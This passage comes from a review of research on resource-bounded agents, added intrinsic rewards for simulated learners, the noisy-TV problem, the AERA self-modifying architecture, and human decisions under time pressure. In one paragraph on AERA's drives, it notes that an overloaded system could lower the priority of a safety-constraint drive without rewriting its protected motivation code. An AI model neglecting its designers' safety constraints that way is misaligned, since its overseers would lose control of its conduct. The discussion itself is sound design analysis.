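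Sorg and colleagues call this a conjecture. They state it as a comparison between the best limited agent and the unlimited one, but the reason they give concerns two unlimited agents, one with the designer's reward and one with some other reward. The agent also has to be unlimited in every respect, including how it represents the world and how it learns, so an agent that can plan forever but represents the world poorly is still limited.

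### A bird that can't plan far enough

In the first experiment, the designer wants a simulated bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird lives on a three-by-three grid, where walls turn the rows into dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the far end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see the worm from anywhere.

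The bird's limit is the number of steps it plans ahead, which Sorg and colleagues varied from 0 to 9. From the worst position, the bird has to plan 8 steps ahead to foresee eating the worm. If the worm is farther away than the bird can plan, all actions look equally good and the bird moves at random.

The added reward was for doing things the bird hadn't done recently. For each action it earned

1 − 1/c

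where c is the number of steps since it last took that action in that place. An action it took 2 steps ago earns 0.5, and one it took 100 steps ago earns 0.99. A bird with this reward moves on to places it hasn't visited for a while instead of dithering, and sooner or later it gets close enough to the worm for its planning to work.

For each planning depth, the experimenters searched for the best mix of this reward and a reward for eating, judging each mix over 10,000 steps. They then compared the best mix with the eating reward alone over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 runs. The added reward made no difference at depth 0, because a bird that doesn't plan can't respond to any reward, or at depth 8 or more, because the eating reward alone already led to the best behaviour. At depths in between, it helped a great deal, sometimes at least as much as planning two steps further.

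The search could always have given the added reward a weight of zero, so the winning mix was expected to do no worse than having no added reward. The more informative result is that the benefit shrank to zero as the bird's limits disappeared, which the conjecture predicts.

### Limits that deeper planning doesn't remove

Three more experiments used birds that could plan any number of steps ahead but had a poor model of their world. The table gives the number of worms eaten per 10,000 steps.

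| Reward or agent | Hidden worm | Dark room | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward (random moves) | 60 | 44 | 18 |
| Eating only | 0.09 | 138 | 335 |
| Best mix found | 745 | 895 | 806 |
| Comparison agent without the handicap, or one that avoids the trouble spot | 1,153 | 903 | 826 |

In the hidden-worm experiment, the bird lived in the same three corridors but could see the worm only when they were on the same square. It kept no record of where it had looked. With the eating reward alone, it ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird moving at random. The best mix of rewards gave recency a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. With that mix, the bird ate about 65% as many worms as one that kept track of where it had looked, even though its model couldn't predict where the food was.

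The dark room consists of two squares that look identical to the bird. Its model treats them as one place, so it expects that if it goes in on one side, it will sometimes come out on the other. With the eating reward alone, it kept going in and coming out on the same side. In the windy world, a fan blows the bird away from the worm. The bird's model leaves out the connection between the worm's position and the wind, so it kept trying to push through.

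In both worlds, the best reward subtracted points wherever the bird's model had been consistently wrong and added a small bonus for actions the bird had rarely tried, so that it would build a model at all. The bird learned to go the long way round. The best weights from the dark room also worked in the wind, where they led to 782 worms instead of 806. This is some evidence that such a reward can work in more than one maze, although both mazes have the same kind of trap and bird.

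Which drive helps a limited machine depends on its limit. Steunebrink and colleagues expect such a machine to benefit from curiosity, and the bird in the corridors did. But in the dark room, most of the benefit came from a drive to avoid things the bird couldn't understand.

The final experiment was the only one in which the designer scored the agent on time. A learner had to swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line in as few steps as possible, and the obvious reward subtracts 1 point per step. The best reward that Sorg and colleagues found subtracted only 0.1 per step and added the height of the tip, on a scale from −1 to 1. It made the learner faster at every level of detail they tried for the learner's estimates, except the coarsest. From many starting points, changing the reward helped more than changing the level of detail. So a designer may get a faster agent by basing most of the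 reward on something other than speed, such as the tip's height.

### Learning to open empty boxes

Barto and colleagues describe a simulation in which the search for a reward function stands in for evolution. The world is a grid of 36 squares divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. The boxes stay in place during an agent's life, but their positions differ between lives. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the food escapes unless the agent eats it at once. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step.

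The experimenters tried 54,000 rewards, each assigning points to combinations of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. They scored each reward by how much food the agent ate in its lifetime. For every reward, they used the learning speed and amount of random exploration that worked best with it, so no reward scored poorly merely because the learner was badly tuned.

In the first condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the second, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The table shows the two most successful rewards of each type in the second condition.

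| Situation | Best reward overall | Best reward based only on eating |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, otherwise | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward overall makes a hungry agent 0.04 points better off when it opens a box, even an empty one. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, so it knew the way by the time food appeared. It also kept using both boxes, while agents with the other reward mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Waiting takes ten steps on average and walking to the other box takes fewer, so using both brings in more food. Some rewards made agents keep both boxes open for even longer, but those agents didn't stop to eat often enough.

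In the first half of its life, the agent could not have learned from experience that boxes would ever contain food. That knowledge came from the search, which had scored complete lives, including their second halves. In *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Lopes and Montesano (2014) similarly justify an early period of play as preparation for a wide range of later problems.

The search selected the reward, and the agent only learned from it. The simulation therefore doesn't show that a limited learner would develop a drive to play on its own.

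Because this world is so small, one can see exactly why the winning reward won. But only the number of points emerged from the search. The experimenters chose to let rewards depend on whether boxes were open, as Sorg and colleagues chose to let them depend on recency. Sorg and colleagues also picked environments that would expose each limit, so we can't tell from their results how often limited agents elsewhere would benefit from an added reward, or by how much.

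### Exploring without an added reward

Rentschler and Roberts's agents explored without an added reward, as long as tasks recurred and the agents could remember earlier rounds. The researchers also compared their agent with two standard rules that have exploration built in: Thompson sampling, and a rule that usually takes the best-looking option but sometimes picks one at random. In the choice among three options, when a task lasted 30 rounds on average, the agent scored 0.70, Thompson sampling 0.61 and the second rule 0.50. With 10 rounds, the agent scored 0.51, Thompson sampling 0.34 and the second rule 0.35. Rentschler and Roberts point out that these rules are meant to do well in the long run, so another method could do better when time is short.

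More memory didn't always improve the agent's score. With three options, the agent scored highest, at 0.79, when its record held 256 tokens, and scored 0.70 with four times as much memory.

The agents on the map also failed in ways the averages don't show. Some never found the goal, and others found it early by chance and then stopped exploring. The worst wasted their time walking into walls. The recency reward would discourage this, since an agent that repeats the same action in the same place has c = 1 and earns nothing for it. Rentschler and Roberts didn't test such a reward because they wanted to know what happens without one.

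This is consistent with the results with birds. If added rewards make up for limits, they should matter less to a capable agent, and this one was a language model with 3 billion parameters working on very small problems. Its training also helped, because it included many tasks in which information from early rounds was useful later, much as Barto and colleagues searched for a reward over many simulated lives. Before each test, the researchers filled the model's record with random actions, so it never had to start exploring with an empty record.

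The two approaches make different predictions for the agent that had only 256 tokens of memory and did badly on the map. If Sorg and colleagues are right, an added reward should help this agent most. But if the agent can't remember what it finds, exploring more may not help it. Running it with and without a recency reward would be an easy way to find out.

### The noisy television

An added reward can also make an agent worse. The simplest curiosity reward gives the agent points for *surprise*, meaning observations that its model considered improbable. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for an ideal learner,

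expected surprise = expected information about how the world works + remaining randomness

The last term is the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how its world worked. It doesn't shrink as the agent learns, so a robot rewarded for surprise would keep watching a screen of random noise. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested it on a grid of 900 squares. On one half, each square shows the same picture of 200 black or white pixels at every visit. On the other half, the picture is random at every visit. The agent starts on the random side, at the border, and trains a model to predict the picture on each square. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's error on the learnable half. The table gives averages over five runs.

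| What the agent is rewarded for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting squares it has seldom visited | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one update of the model | 2.94 |
| Prediction error above an estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error above the true noise | 1.74 |

A model that predicted "half black, half white" for every pixel would have an error of 7.07. The agent rewarded for prediction error therefore learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. Within a few thousand steps, it was spending all its time among the random pictures.

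Rewarding *learning progress*, as in Schmidhuber's theory, is supposed to prevent this. The simplest version avoided the complete failure but still finished behind random moves on average. Bhaskara and Wang blame measurement noise, since each reward depends on a single observation. Testing the model on the picture it has just trained on may add to the problem, because the update makes the model fit that picture slightly better even if the picture never appears again. The comparison with random moves is also uncertain, because each was run only five times, their results overlap, and random moves do unusually well in a grid with no walls.

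Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second model, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain on each square, and rewards the agent only for error above that estimate. A random picture's error and remaining error are both about 7.07, so it earns nothing. The critic's estimate for the random half came within 5% of the true value after 400 steps, long before the main model had learned the pictures. Learning that a square is unpredictable is easier than learning what a predictable one looks like. Late in training, the agent spent 71% of its time on the learnable half, compared with 43% for random moves.

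Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tried a similar idea in more complicated worlds. Their agent also trains a second model to estimate how large the error was before the latest update, and the reward is how far the present error has fallen below that estimate. In a simulated 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, the agent reached an average of 1,348 across three versions of the maze, 95 more than the next best method, but another method did slightly better in the version without noise.

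The disadvantage was clearer in a task where the agent drives a car in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The table gives the share of possible positions and speeds that the agent reached.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91% | 61% |
| Prediction error for things the agent can control | 91% | 13% |

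The difference between 67% and 61% is small given how much the five runs varied, but the drop from 91% to 13% is large. A designer who knows the world contains no noise should prefer one of the other rewards, while one who isn't sure gives up some exploration for protection against noise.

Other methods besides rewarding learning progress can protect a curious agent from noise. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes a curiosity method based on learned representations of how situations are related in time, instead of on prediction error. Its agent visited every part of a 256 by 256 grid that included a noisy region, so the noise didn't trap it, but this doesn't show that the agent learned about every place it visited.

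Measuring learning progress takes computation too, since the agent normally has to retrain its model during exploration. Elmoznino and colleagues tried to avoid this retraining by using models that learn from the record they take as input. Their proposed reward compares how well the model predicts later observations with and without the present one in the record. The difference is meant to measure how much the agent learned from the present observation.

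The reward can be misleading in a building. If the robot already knows the whole floor plan, seeing the lift still helps it work out where it is and predict the next picture, so the reward is positive even though the robot has learned nothing about how the building works. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions equals the true information gain in every environment. But they find a large class of problems in which their reward gets arbitrarily close to it as the record grows. In these problems, the result of each action doesn't depend on where the last one left the agent, as when a scientist chooses which of several independent experiments to run next.

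## AERA, an architecture built to work within fixed time and memory

AERA has to keep up with people who are talking and gesturing in front of it, whereas the simulated worlds of birds and boxes stood still while the agents calculated. AERA also has a fixed amount of memory. Researchers in Iceland, Switzerland and elsewhere built it in a European project called HUMANOBS, which aimed to make machines learn social skills by watching people. The name stands for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. "Autocatalytic" means that AERA adds and deletes parts of its own program as it runs, "endogenous" means that its behaviour comes from its own goals and knowledge, and "reflective" means that it keeps records of its own operation and can reason about them.

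### Models and drives

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA's knowledge as a large collection of small programs called *models*. Each model links two patterns, A and B, on the assumption that A leads to B. One might link grabbing a block to having the block in the hand. AERA can run this model forwards: when it observes a grab, it predicts that the block will be in the hand. It can also run the model backwards: if its goal is to have the block in the hand, it sets the subgoal of grabbing the block. A chain of such models leads from a distant goal down to a command that a motor or loudspeaker can carry out.

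AERA scores each model's reliability by dividing its successful predictions by one more than its total number of predictions. A model that was right on its only attempt scores 0.5, and one that was right 99 times in 100 scores 0.98, so new models start with little influence. The likelihood of a prediction or subgoal is the product of the reliabilities along the chain that produced it. A chain of three models that each score 0.9 gives a likelihood of 0.73, so long plans count for less than short ones. AERA deletes models whose reliability falls too low.

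AERA builds new models when a prediction fails or when it reaches a goal unexpectedly. It searches its recent observations and guesses that an earlier event was the cause. Many of these guesses are wrong, and AERA discards them when their later predictions fail. In one of Nivel and colleagues' examples, AERA has to find out which bus goes to Reykjavik University. Two yellow buses on line 19 with different licence plates get there, so it builds a more general model that ignores the plate.

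The user supplies AERA's *drives*, which are its top-level goals and constraints. AERA can't directly observe whether it has satisfied a drive such as "keep operating successfully", so the programmers also write a few models that connect each drive to something observable, such as a reward from the owner. AERA starts from a "seed" made up of these drives and models, along with some basic commands and categories for its sensors.

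AERA may rewrite much of its own code, but not the part that manages its motivations, because changing that part might let it escape the constraints its designers imposed. A delivery robot built this way could learn a new route but could not delete its drive to deliver. Any new drive, including one to be curious or to save time, would have to come from the designers. However, Nivel and colleagues list lowering the priority of some drives as one remedy when AERA has too much to do. If one of those drives were a safety constraint, an overloaded AERA could neglect it without rewriting any code.

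### Choosing the next job

A system with thousands of models and a constant stream of observations can't run every model on every observation. Helgason (2013), in *General Attention Mechanism for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, notes that researchers usually call the management of such mental resources "attention". Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2015), in *Anytime Bounded Rationality*, describe how AERA does it. They divide all its thinking into small *jobs*, each of which applies one program to one input. An input can be an observation, a prediction, a goal or a record of what AERA itself has just done. Several jobs run at once, and AERA ranks the waiting ones by

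priority = relevance of the model × value of attending to the input

The value of attending to an input is its urgency times its likelihood. In the 2013 version, Nivel and colleagues define urgency as

urgency = 1 − (time until this input's deadline) / (longest time until any input's deadline + U)

U is a small constant that keeps the result above zero. AERA measures time in microseconds with an external clock. As printed, the formula gives an input the maximum urgency of 1 once its deadline has passed, but according to the accompanying text, an expired goal has zero urgency, which makes more sense.

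A model is relevant if its current results are worth attending to. For a job that makes a prediction, the relevant results are the goals the model has produced, and for a job that sets a subgoal, they are the model's predictions. AERA therefore tends to predict things that bear on its goals and to pursue goals that bear on what is happening.

Suppose a delivery robot with this scheduler has three predictions it could work on, and U is 2 seconds. All the numbers are invented. The last column shows the priorities after the robot also stores an appointment an hour away, with likelihoods and relevance held fixed.

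| Prediction | Time left | Likelihood | Relevance of the model | Priority | Priority with the appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lift doors will close | 2 seconds | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Someone will enter the corridor | 10 seconds | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| The parcel desk will close | 58 seconds | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

At first, the robot works on the lift doors. Once the appointment is in memory, 2 seconds and 58 seconds are both very short compared with an hour, so all three urgencies are close to 1 and the parcel desk moves from last place to first. This would often happen in a system that plans over minutes and hours at once. Relevance also changes with urgency in AERA, so the real effect could be smaller or larger than in this example.

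AERA lowers the value of pursuing a goal when it predicts that the goal state will occur anyway. For example, a robot has little reason to work out how to open a door that someone is about to hold open for it. AERA also raises and lowers the priorities of jobs as it learns more, so an old job can overtake a newer one. It keeps postponing jobs whose priority stays low, and eventually cancels them.

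Ranking jobs also takes time, and a full ranking would take longer as the list grew. Nivel and colleagues limit this by having each worker thread (one of the parallel processes that run the jobs) update the priorities of only a fixed number of jobs at a time, with a different selection each time. A thread that updates 100 priorities at a time does the same amount of ranking whether there are 1,000 jobs or 10,000. AERA never calculates whether the ranking is worth making, so it avoids a regress of deciding how to decide. However, a thread may miss the most valuable job because that job's priority is out of date.

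AERA also never calculates whether a job is worth the time it takes. It keeps running the highest-ranked jobs, and deadlines determine when it has to act. Its efficient use of time is built into a fixed program, so it would work the same way even if none of its drives concerned time. In this respect, it resembles Icard's agent that manages its resources well without having a desire to.

### Staying within the memory budget

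New models and observations produce new jobs, whose results produce more jobs, so the amount of data could grow exponentially. A process called the eraser estimates how much new data will arrive, based on how fast AERA has been creating and deleting data, and makes room in advance. If the memory has room for a million items and already contains 950,000, an estimate of 80,000 new items means the eraser has to delete 30,000.

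AERA first discards observations that have not helped achieve a goal for a long time, unreliable models that have not made a correct prediction recently, and jobs with the lowest priority. This suits an agent whose near future resembles its recent past. An observation that would matter only in a fire drill could be among the first discarded, since it may not have helped with any goal for a year.

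### Two goals in conflict

An anytime algorithm always has an answer ready, and AERA is meant to have plans ready in the same way. It works backwards from each goal to possible subgoals and marks them as *simulated*, meaning that it evaluates them without acting on them. It then predicts how achieving these subgoals would affect its other goals. It does this for many plans in parallel and continually revises them.

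Suppose the robot has to deliver a parcel upstairs by minute 5 and reach its charger by minute 6. To deliver the parcel, it has to take the lift, which it has to call at minute 2. Its simulation shows that if it goes upstairs, it won't get back to the charger in time.

At minute 2, the plan for the parcel reaches its first deadline, so AERA has to decide whether to commit to it. The robot would commit at once if the plan harmed none of the goals it is already pursuing. Because the plan conflicts with charging, the robot compares the *importance* of the two goals, which is urgency times likelihood, this time ignoring whether they might come about anyway. For goals that come directly from the user, the user sets the likelihood, so it works as a weight. In this example, the weights are 0.9 for the parcel and 0.8 for charging, the robot's most distant deadline is at minute 11, and U is 1 minute.

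| Time | Deadline for the parcel | Importance of the parcel | Importance of charging | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 2 | Minute 5 | 0.63 | 0.48 | Commits to the lift and calls it |
| Minute 3 | Minute 9 | 0.30 | 0.53 | Returns the lift plan to simulation |

At minute 2, the parcel is more important, so the robot commits to taking the lift and to all the subgoals in that plan, but it keeps simulating the drive to the charger. At minute 3, while the robot is still waiting for the lift, the recipient says she doesn't need the parcel until minute 9. Charging is now more important, so the robot withdraws its commitment to the lift and can set off for the charger without planning the trip again. It can't undo actions it has already taken, so the lift will still come.

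The 2013 version of AERA cancelled the goal that lost such a comparison. Nivel and colleagues give two reasons for keeping that goal instead. AERA may later find a way to achieve both goals, or the losing goal may succeed unexpectedly and give AERA something to learn from.

The rule for importance can rank a minor goal above a vital one, because it has no separate measure of how bad failure would be and rates a goal as more important when its deadline is nearer. If the most distant deadline is 9 minutes away, a minor errand with a weight of 0.5 that is due in 1 minute has an importance of 0.45. A vital delivery with the maximum weight of 1 that is due in 7 minutes has an importance of only 0.30, so the robot will run the errand if it can't do both.

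### Self-compilation, and when to do it

AERA's scheduler sets the order of its reasoning tasks, and *self-compilation* is supposed to make them run faster. AERA normally interprets its models one at a time. Steunebrink and colleagues describe a process that looks for chains of models that AERA uses often and that have proved reliable. For each chain, it writes a C++ program that does the same calculation, compiles it into machine code and links it into AERA while AERA is running. AERA moves the original models to disk and can retrieve them if the compiled version starts to make mistakes.

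Compiling a chain of steps saves time and working memory but takes up more disk space, which Steunebrink and colleagues consider worthwhile because disk space is the least precious of the three. However, AERA can't inspect or adjust the steps inside a compiled chain, so it should compile only skills that no longer need to change.

Compiling also takes time. If a chain takes 50 milliseconds to interpret and 5 to run once compiled, and compiling takes 20 seconds (invented figures), AERA has to use the compiled chain about 445 times before it saves time overall. Compiling during a conversation would be a mistake, which is one reason for Steunebrink and colleagues' schedule of Work, Play and Dream.

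During *Work*, the machine pursues the user's goals with what it already knows. It stores surprising events for later and may learn from them if it has spare processing power, but it doesn't explore. *Play* begins when it has no goals left or doesn't know how to achieve the ones it has. It then explores out of curiosity, with someone nearby who can switch it off. Steunebrink and colleagues want this supervision even for machines in virtual environments.

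*Dream* is for times when nobody can supervise the machine, such as at lunch or at night. The machine is disconnected from its surroundings so it can't damage anything. It works through the surprising events it has stored, compresses what it knows and compiles reliable skills. If time remains, it invents tasks for the next day's play. When its store of unprocessed events is full, the machine is in a sense "tired" and needs to dream before it can take in more.

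For Play, the machine also needs a way to choose what to explore. Steunebrink and colleagues suggest looking for models whose reliability is quickly rising or falling, and testing them. If the robot's model "pressing this button opens the door" has recently become much less reliable, the robot would make pressing the button a goal and see what happens. They hadn't yet built this into AERA, and they call scheduling all these activities a separate challenge.

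AERA had a rule for choosing which surprises to study. According to the 2013 technical report by Nivel and colleagues, the priority of learning about a type of prediction depends on how far its success rate has dropped below its previous best. If AERA used to predict a person's answers correctly 90% of the time and now manages only 60%, finding out why gets high priority. Predictions that have always been right half the time get none, which helps AERA avoid wasting some effort on noise. But if its first prediction about a coin toss happens to be right, the previous best is 100%, and AERA will keep trying to explain the drop to 50%. The rule also ranks only surprises that have already happened and doesn't lead AERA to look for new ones.

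### The interviews

Nivel and colleagues tested a version of AERA called S1 on conversation. One person interviewed another through a kind of video conference in which each saw the other as an animated figure behind a desk with objects on it. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, and software recognised their words and analysed their intonation. S1 received all this data in real time. Once it could predict the main events accurately, it took the place of one person and talked to the other. It did this both as interviewer and as interviewee.

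| | Moving blocks | Talking about recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Five cubes and spheres in two colours | Six, including a can, two bottles and a newspaper |
| Speech | Short instructions from the interviewer | Questions and answers with a vocabulary of 100 words |
| Time spent observing | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

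In the block experiment, the interviewer pointed while giving instructions such as to take a cube and put it "there". The seed gave S1 the drive to please the interviewer, defined as getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask a new question. S1 learned to connect "there" with the pointing gesture and "it" with the object just mentioned. In the recycling experiment, it also learned to put words in the right order without being given a grammar. This training took much longer, which Nivel and colleagues attribute mainly to the number of possible sentences.

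They judged the results by watching the recordings and looking for *t-patterns*, sequences of events that recur in the same order and at similar intervals more often than expected by chance. The most frequent pattern in the recycling interviews was a question followed by an answer, whether S1 was the interviewer, the interviewee or absent. A pattern of 49 events also occurred in all three cases, although two people produced somewhat more complex patterns than S1 and a person did.

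The clearest example of control under time pressure came when the experimenters limited the length of the interview. S1 had seen the human interviewer interrupt the other person near the end, when time was running out. When S1 was the interviewer, the person answering deliberately talked for too long during the first questions, which S1 had never observed. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and that its goals would fail, so it interrupted while there was still time for the later questions. It had connected interrupting to the deadline instead of copying the timing it had seen.

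### How much the interviews can show

Learning all this from observation was impressive for a system with such a small seed, but the test was narrow. S1 observed only two people, both its developers, and in the recycling experiment it then talked to one of them. Nivel and colleagues expect its skills to carry over to other people because the developers weren't trained actors and had no script, but they report no test with strangers.

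The significance of S1's zero errors also depends on how many turns it took. The recordings of the recycling interviews lasted tens of minutes in each role. At the rate S1 observed in training, half an hour contains about 200 turns. If mistakes are independent, a system that makes one in 1.5% of its turns would still complete 200 turns without a mistake about 5% of the time.

The published accounts also differ on speed. In 2013, Nivel and colleagues wrote that S1's turn-taking in the second experiment seemed slightly slower than is typical between people, but in 2015 they reported no difference in response times. A slight delay matters little to a listener, but response time is one of the few direct measures of how well a scheduler works.

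Neither work measures how much the scheduler contributed. One could test this by comparing S1 with a version that uses the same models but processes jobs in order of arrival, slowing the processor step by step and counting the missed deadlines in both. Nivel and colleagues report no such comparison, and no figures for how many jobs S1 had to postpone or cancel. If the computer was fast enough to run nearly every job in time, a much simpler scheduler might have produced the same interviews. The interruption shows that S1 could reason about a deadline, but not that it rationed its own thinking to meet one.

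The interviews don't test any of the three motives in Steunebrink and colleagues' title either. S1 met its deadline because the experimenters had imposed one. It didn't use AERA's ability to monitor and adjust its own processing, and Nivel and colleagues said they planned to use self-compilation later, so there is no measured gain in speed. They also state that AERA lacked curiosity and learned entirely from observation.

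The two accounts even differ on whether S1 experimented with its own body. According to the 2015 paper, S1 learned what its commands do by trying out a few at random, which is known as motor babbling. The 2013 technical report says the seed already contained this knowledge, and the developers had ruled out motor babbling for S1 because they would have had to insert the necessary goals by hand. Curiosity played no part in either case, since a random command isn't chosen for what the system could learn from it.

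### OpenAERA

Work on AERA continues at Reykjavik University and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, which have published the code as OpenAERA. OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA* gives the system a second name, Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture, and lists the technology company Cisco as a funder since 2019. It also calls AERA the only system that can achieve bounded recursive self-improvement, meaning that it keeps improving itself within limits set by its designers. The interviews are weak evidence for this claim. In 2013, the developers wrote that their approach would have to scale up to show self-improvement in general, and that it was too early to say whether it would.

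OpenAERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* still lists the main ideas of the 2015 control scheme among the design aims, such as simulating several courses of action before committing to one and cutting back on less critical thinking when resources are scarce. But research seems to have moved in other directions. The papers in OpenAERA's *Publications* run to 2023 and cover subjects such as transferring knowledge between tasks, reasoning about causes and explaining the system's own decisions. No title after 2015 mentions scheduling, curiosity or self-compilation.

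OpenAERA's documentation has a table of functions that marks which ones the developers have demonstrated. As of May 2026, the functions not marked as demonstrated included focusing on inputs that matter to current goals and predictions, and learning from the unexpected achievement of a goal, one of the two kinds of surprise that were supposed to drive learning in the 2013 design. They also included taking actions to find out which of two conflicting models is right, the listed function closest to curiosity. The table doesn't mention self-compilation, Play or Dream.

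## Experiments on time pressure, effort and curiosity in people

AERA interrupted a talkative interviewee because time was running out, but its developers never measured whether it rationed its own thinking. Psychologists can look for such rationing in people by varying how much time is available, or how much each second is worth, and recording what people look at, how long they take and how well they choose.

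### Fifteen seconds to choose a bet

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) first worked out which strategies would suit a person in a hurry. They simulated ten ways of choosing on a computer, breaking each into elementary steps such as reading a number or comparing two numbers. Each problem had two, five or eight options, described by two, five or eight attributes that differed in importance. They scored the strategies on a scale where random choice gets 0 and always choosing the best option gets 1.

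The most thorough rule multiplies every value by its weight, adds up the results for each option and takes the highest total. On average, it needs 28 steps for the smallest problems and 400 for the largest. With a limit of 50 steps, it often chooses among the few options it has already evaluated, and for one type of problem its score fell from 1 to about 0.2. Another rule, *elimination by aspects*, starts with the most important attribute, drops every option below a cutoff and moves on to the next attribute until one option remains. Its score fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, and under the 50-step limit it was the most accurate rule for three of the four types of problem. It does well because it examines part of the information about every option early, whereas the thorough rule may run out of time before it reaches the best one.

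Payne and colleagues then tested whether people make the same switch. Sixteen students chose among sets of four bets. Each bet had four possible payoffs of up to $9.99, and the probabilities of the four outcomes were the same for every bet in a set. Boxes on a screen hid the numbers, and each box opened only while the student pointed at it with a mouse, so the computer could record the whole search. Half of the 40 problems had a 15-second limit. At the end, the experimenters played one of the chosen bets for real money. Another experiment, with ten students, had a 25-second limit.

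| | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Total time spent looking | 25.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds | 26.2 seconds | 12.8 seconds |
| Time per box | 0.67 seconds | 0.49 seconds | 0.65 seconds | 0.56 seconds |
| Share of time on the most probable outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

Under both time limits, students read faster and opened fewer boxes. They also spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most probable outcome, though the difference under the 25-second limit could be due to chance.

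To detect a change of strategy, the experimenters scored the order in which students opened the boxes. A score of 1 means always moving to another payoff of the same bet, and −1 means always comparing different bets on the same outcome, as elimination by aspects does. The 15-second limit moved the average from −0.22 to −0.28, just short of statistical significance. The 25-second limit had no detectable effect. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then concentrate on the most important information, and change strategy only when that isn't enough. This order is plausible, but the evidence for it is a comparison of two small groups and one borderline result.

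A short limit also forces some of these changes. Even at 0.49 seconds per box, opening 35 boxes takes 17 seconds, so students with 15 seconds had to open fewer. The effect of the probabilities is better evidence that people choose their strategies. In some sets, one outcome was much more probable than the others, so comparing the bets on that outcome alone was an accurate shortcut. In other sets, the probabilities were similar and the shortcut was less accurate, although it took just as many steps. The average score was −0.37 in sets with one dominant outcome and −0.12 in the others, a difference about four times as large as the effect of the 15-second limit. Students therefore seem to have noticed when the shortcut would work. Even with no time limit, they opened fewer boxes in the sets with one dominant outcome.

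The students had to learn some of this. With a 15-second limit, average accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.48, but nearly all of the loss occurred in the first 20 problems. By the second half, students did about as well with the limit as without it. The score counts only expected winnings, so a student who preferred a safer bet would lose points even if she chose the bet she wanted. When Payne and colleagues published the work in a psychology journal in 1988, they called people "highly adaptive" to time pressure. The students' speed and selectivity support this well, better than their changes of strategy do.

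### When every second costs money

Many decisions have no deadline but yield less the longer they take. Payne, Bettman and Luce (1996), in *When time is money*, studied this kind of pressure in two experiments and found that people generally adapted to it. But when delay reduced the payoff, people whose goal was to choose accurately had a lower expected payoff than people whose goal was to save effort. They probably kept thinking after the loss from delay exceeded the gain from a better choice. The stopping rule for anytime algorithms avoids this mistake by measuring both in the same units, whereas a person told to be accurate may overlook the loss from delay.

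Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) also reduced people's payoffs the longer they took over risky choices. People decided faster when delay cost them more, and having less time led to more mistakes, as the theory predicts. They also warn that more mistakes on slower decisions don't show that extra thinking is useless or harmful, because the slower decisions may be harder. Suppose someone spends 2 seconds on an easy choice and is right 95% of the time, and spends 6 seconds on a hard one and is right 70% of the time (invented numbers). She might do even worse on the hard choices if she hurried.

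In these experiments, the task set the penalty for delay. Outside the laboratory, people have to work out for themselves what their time is worth, and they often don't. *Spending time vs money* (2012) cites research in which people ignored the value of their time when nobody mentioned it, and underestimated it when someone did. For example, a person who could earn $30 in an hour may spend that hour driving across town to save $20. The calculation was easier for the delivery robot that earned 4.24 points per second, because it had only one kind of work and its rate of earning was known. *Performance-gated deliberation* points out that the value of time depends on alternatives at several levels, such as leaving a task or leaving a career, and that these alternatives change.

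### Falling back on habit

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested the formula in which deliberation shifts an agent's choices away from its habits and towards better actions. Thirty people solved puzzles online. Each puzzle showed six patches around a centre with three spots, and each patch showed two of the three positions in black or white. The person had to colour the centre's spots so that they matched every patch in at least one position. Only one of the eight possible colourings solved each puzzle.

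The participants practised four puzzles over 90 trials of 10 seconds each. They then did 285 test trials that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. They didn't know in advance how long a test trial would last, but a signal appeared one second before the end. They could change their answer until time ran out, much as an anytime algorithm can revise its answer until it is interrupted.

With less time, people's answers moved towards the pattern of answers they gave most often overall. In the formula, this pattern is the prior Q, and β sets how strongly the facts of the puzzle can change it. When Ortega and Stocker fitted the formula to each person's choices, β rose by about the same amount with every doubling of the time.

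To see why the prior matters, suppose a question has only two possible answers. The right answer is worth 2 units more than the wrong one, but out of habit the person would give the wrong one 80% of the time.

| Time available | β | Chance of the right answer, with the habit | Chance without any habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time to think | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 1.25 seconds | 0.5 | 40% | 73% |
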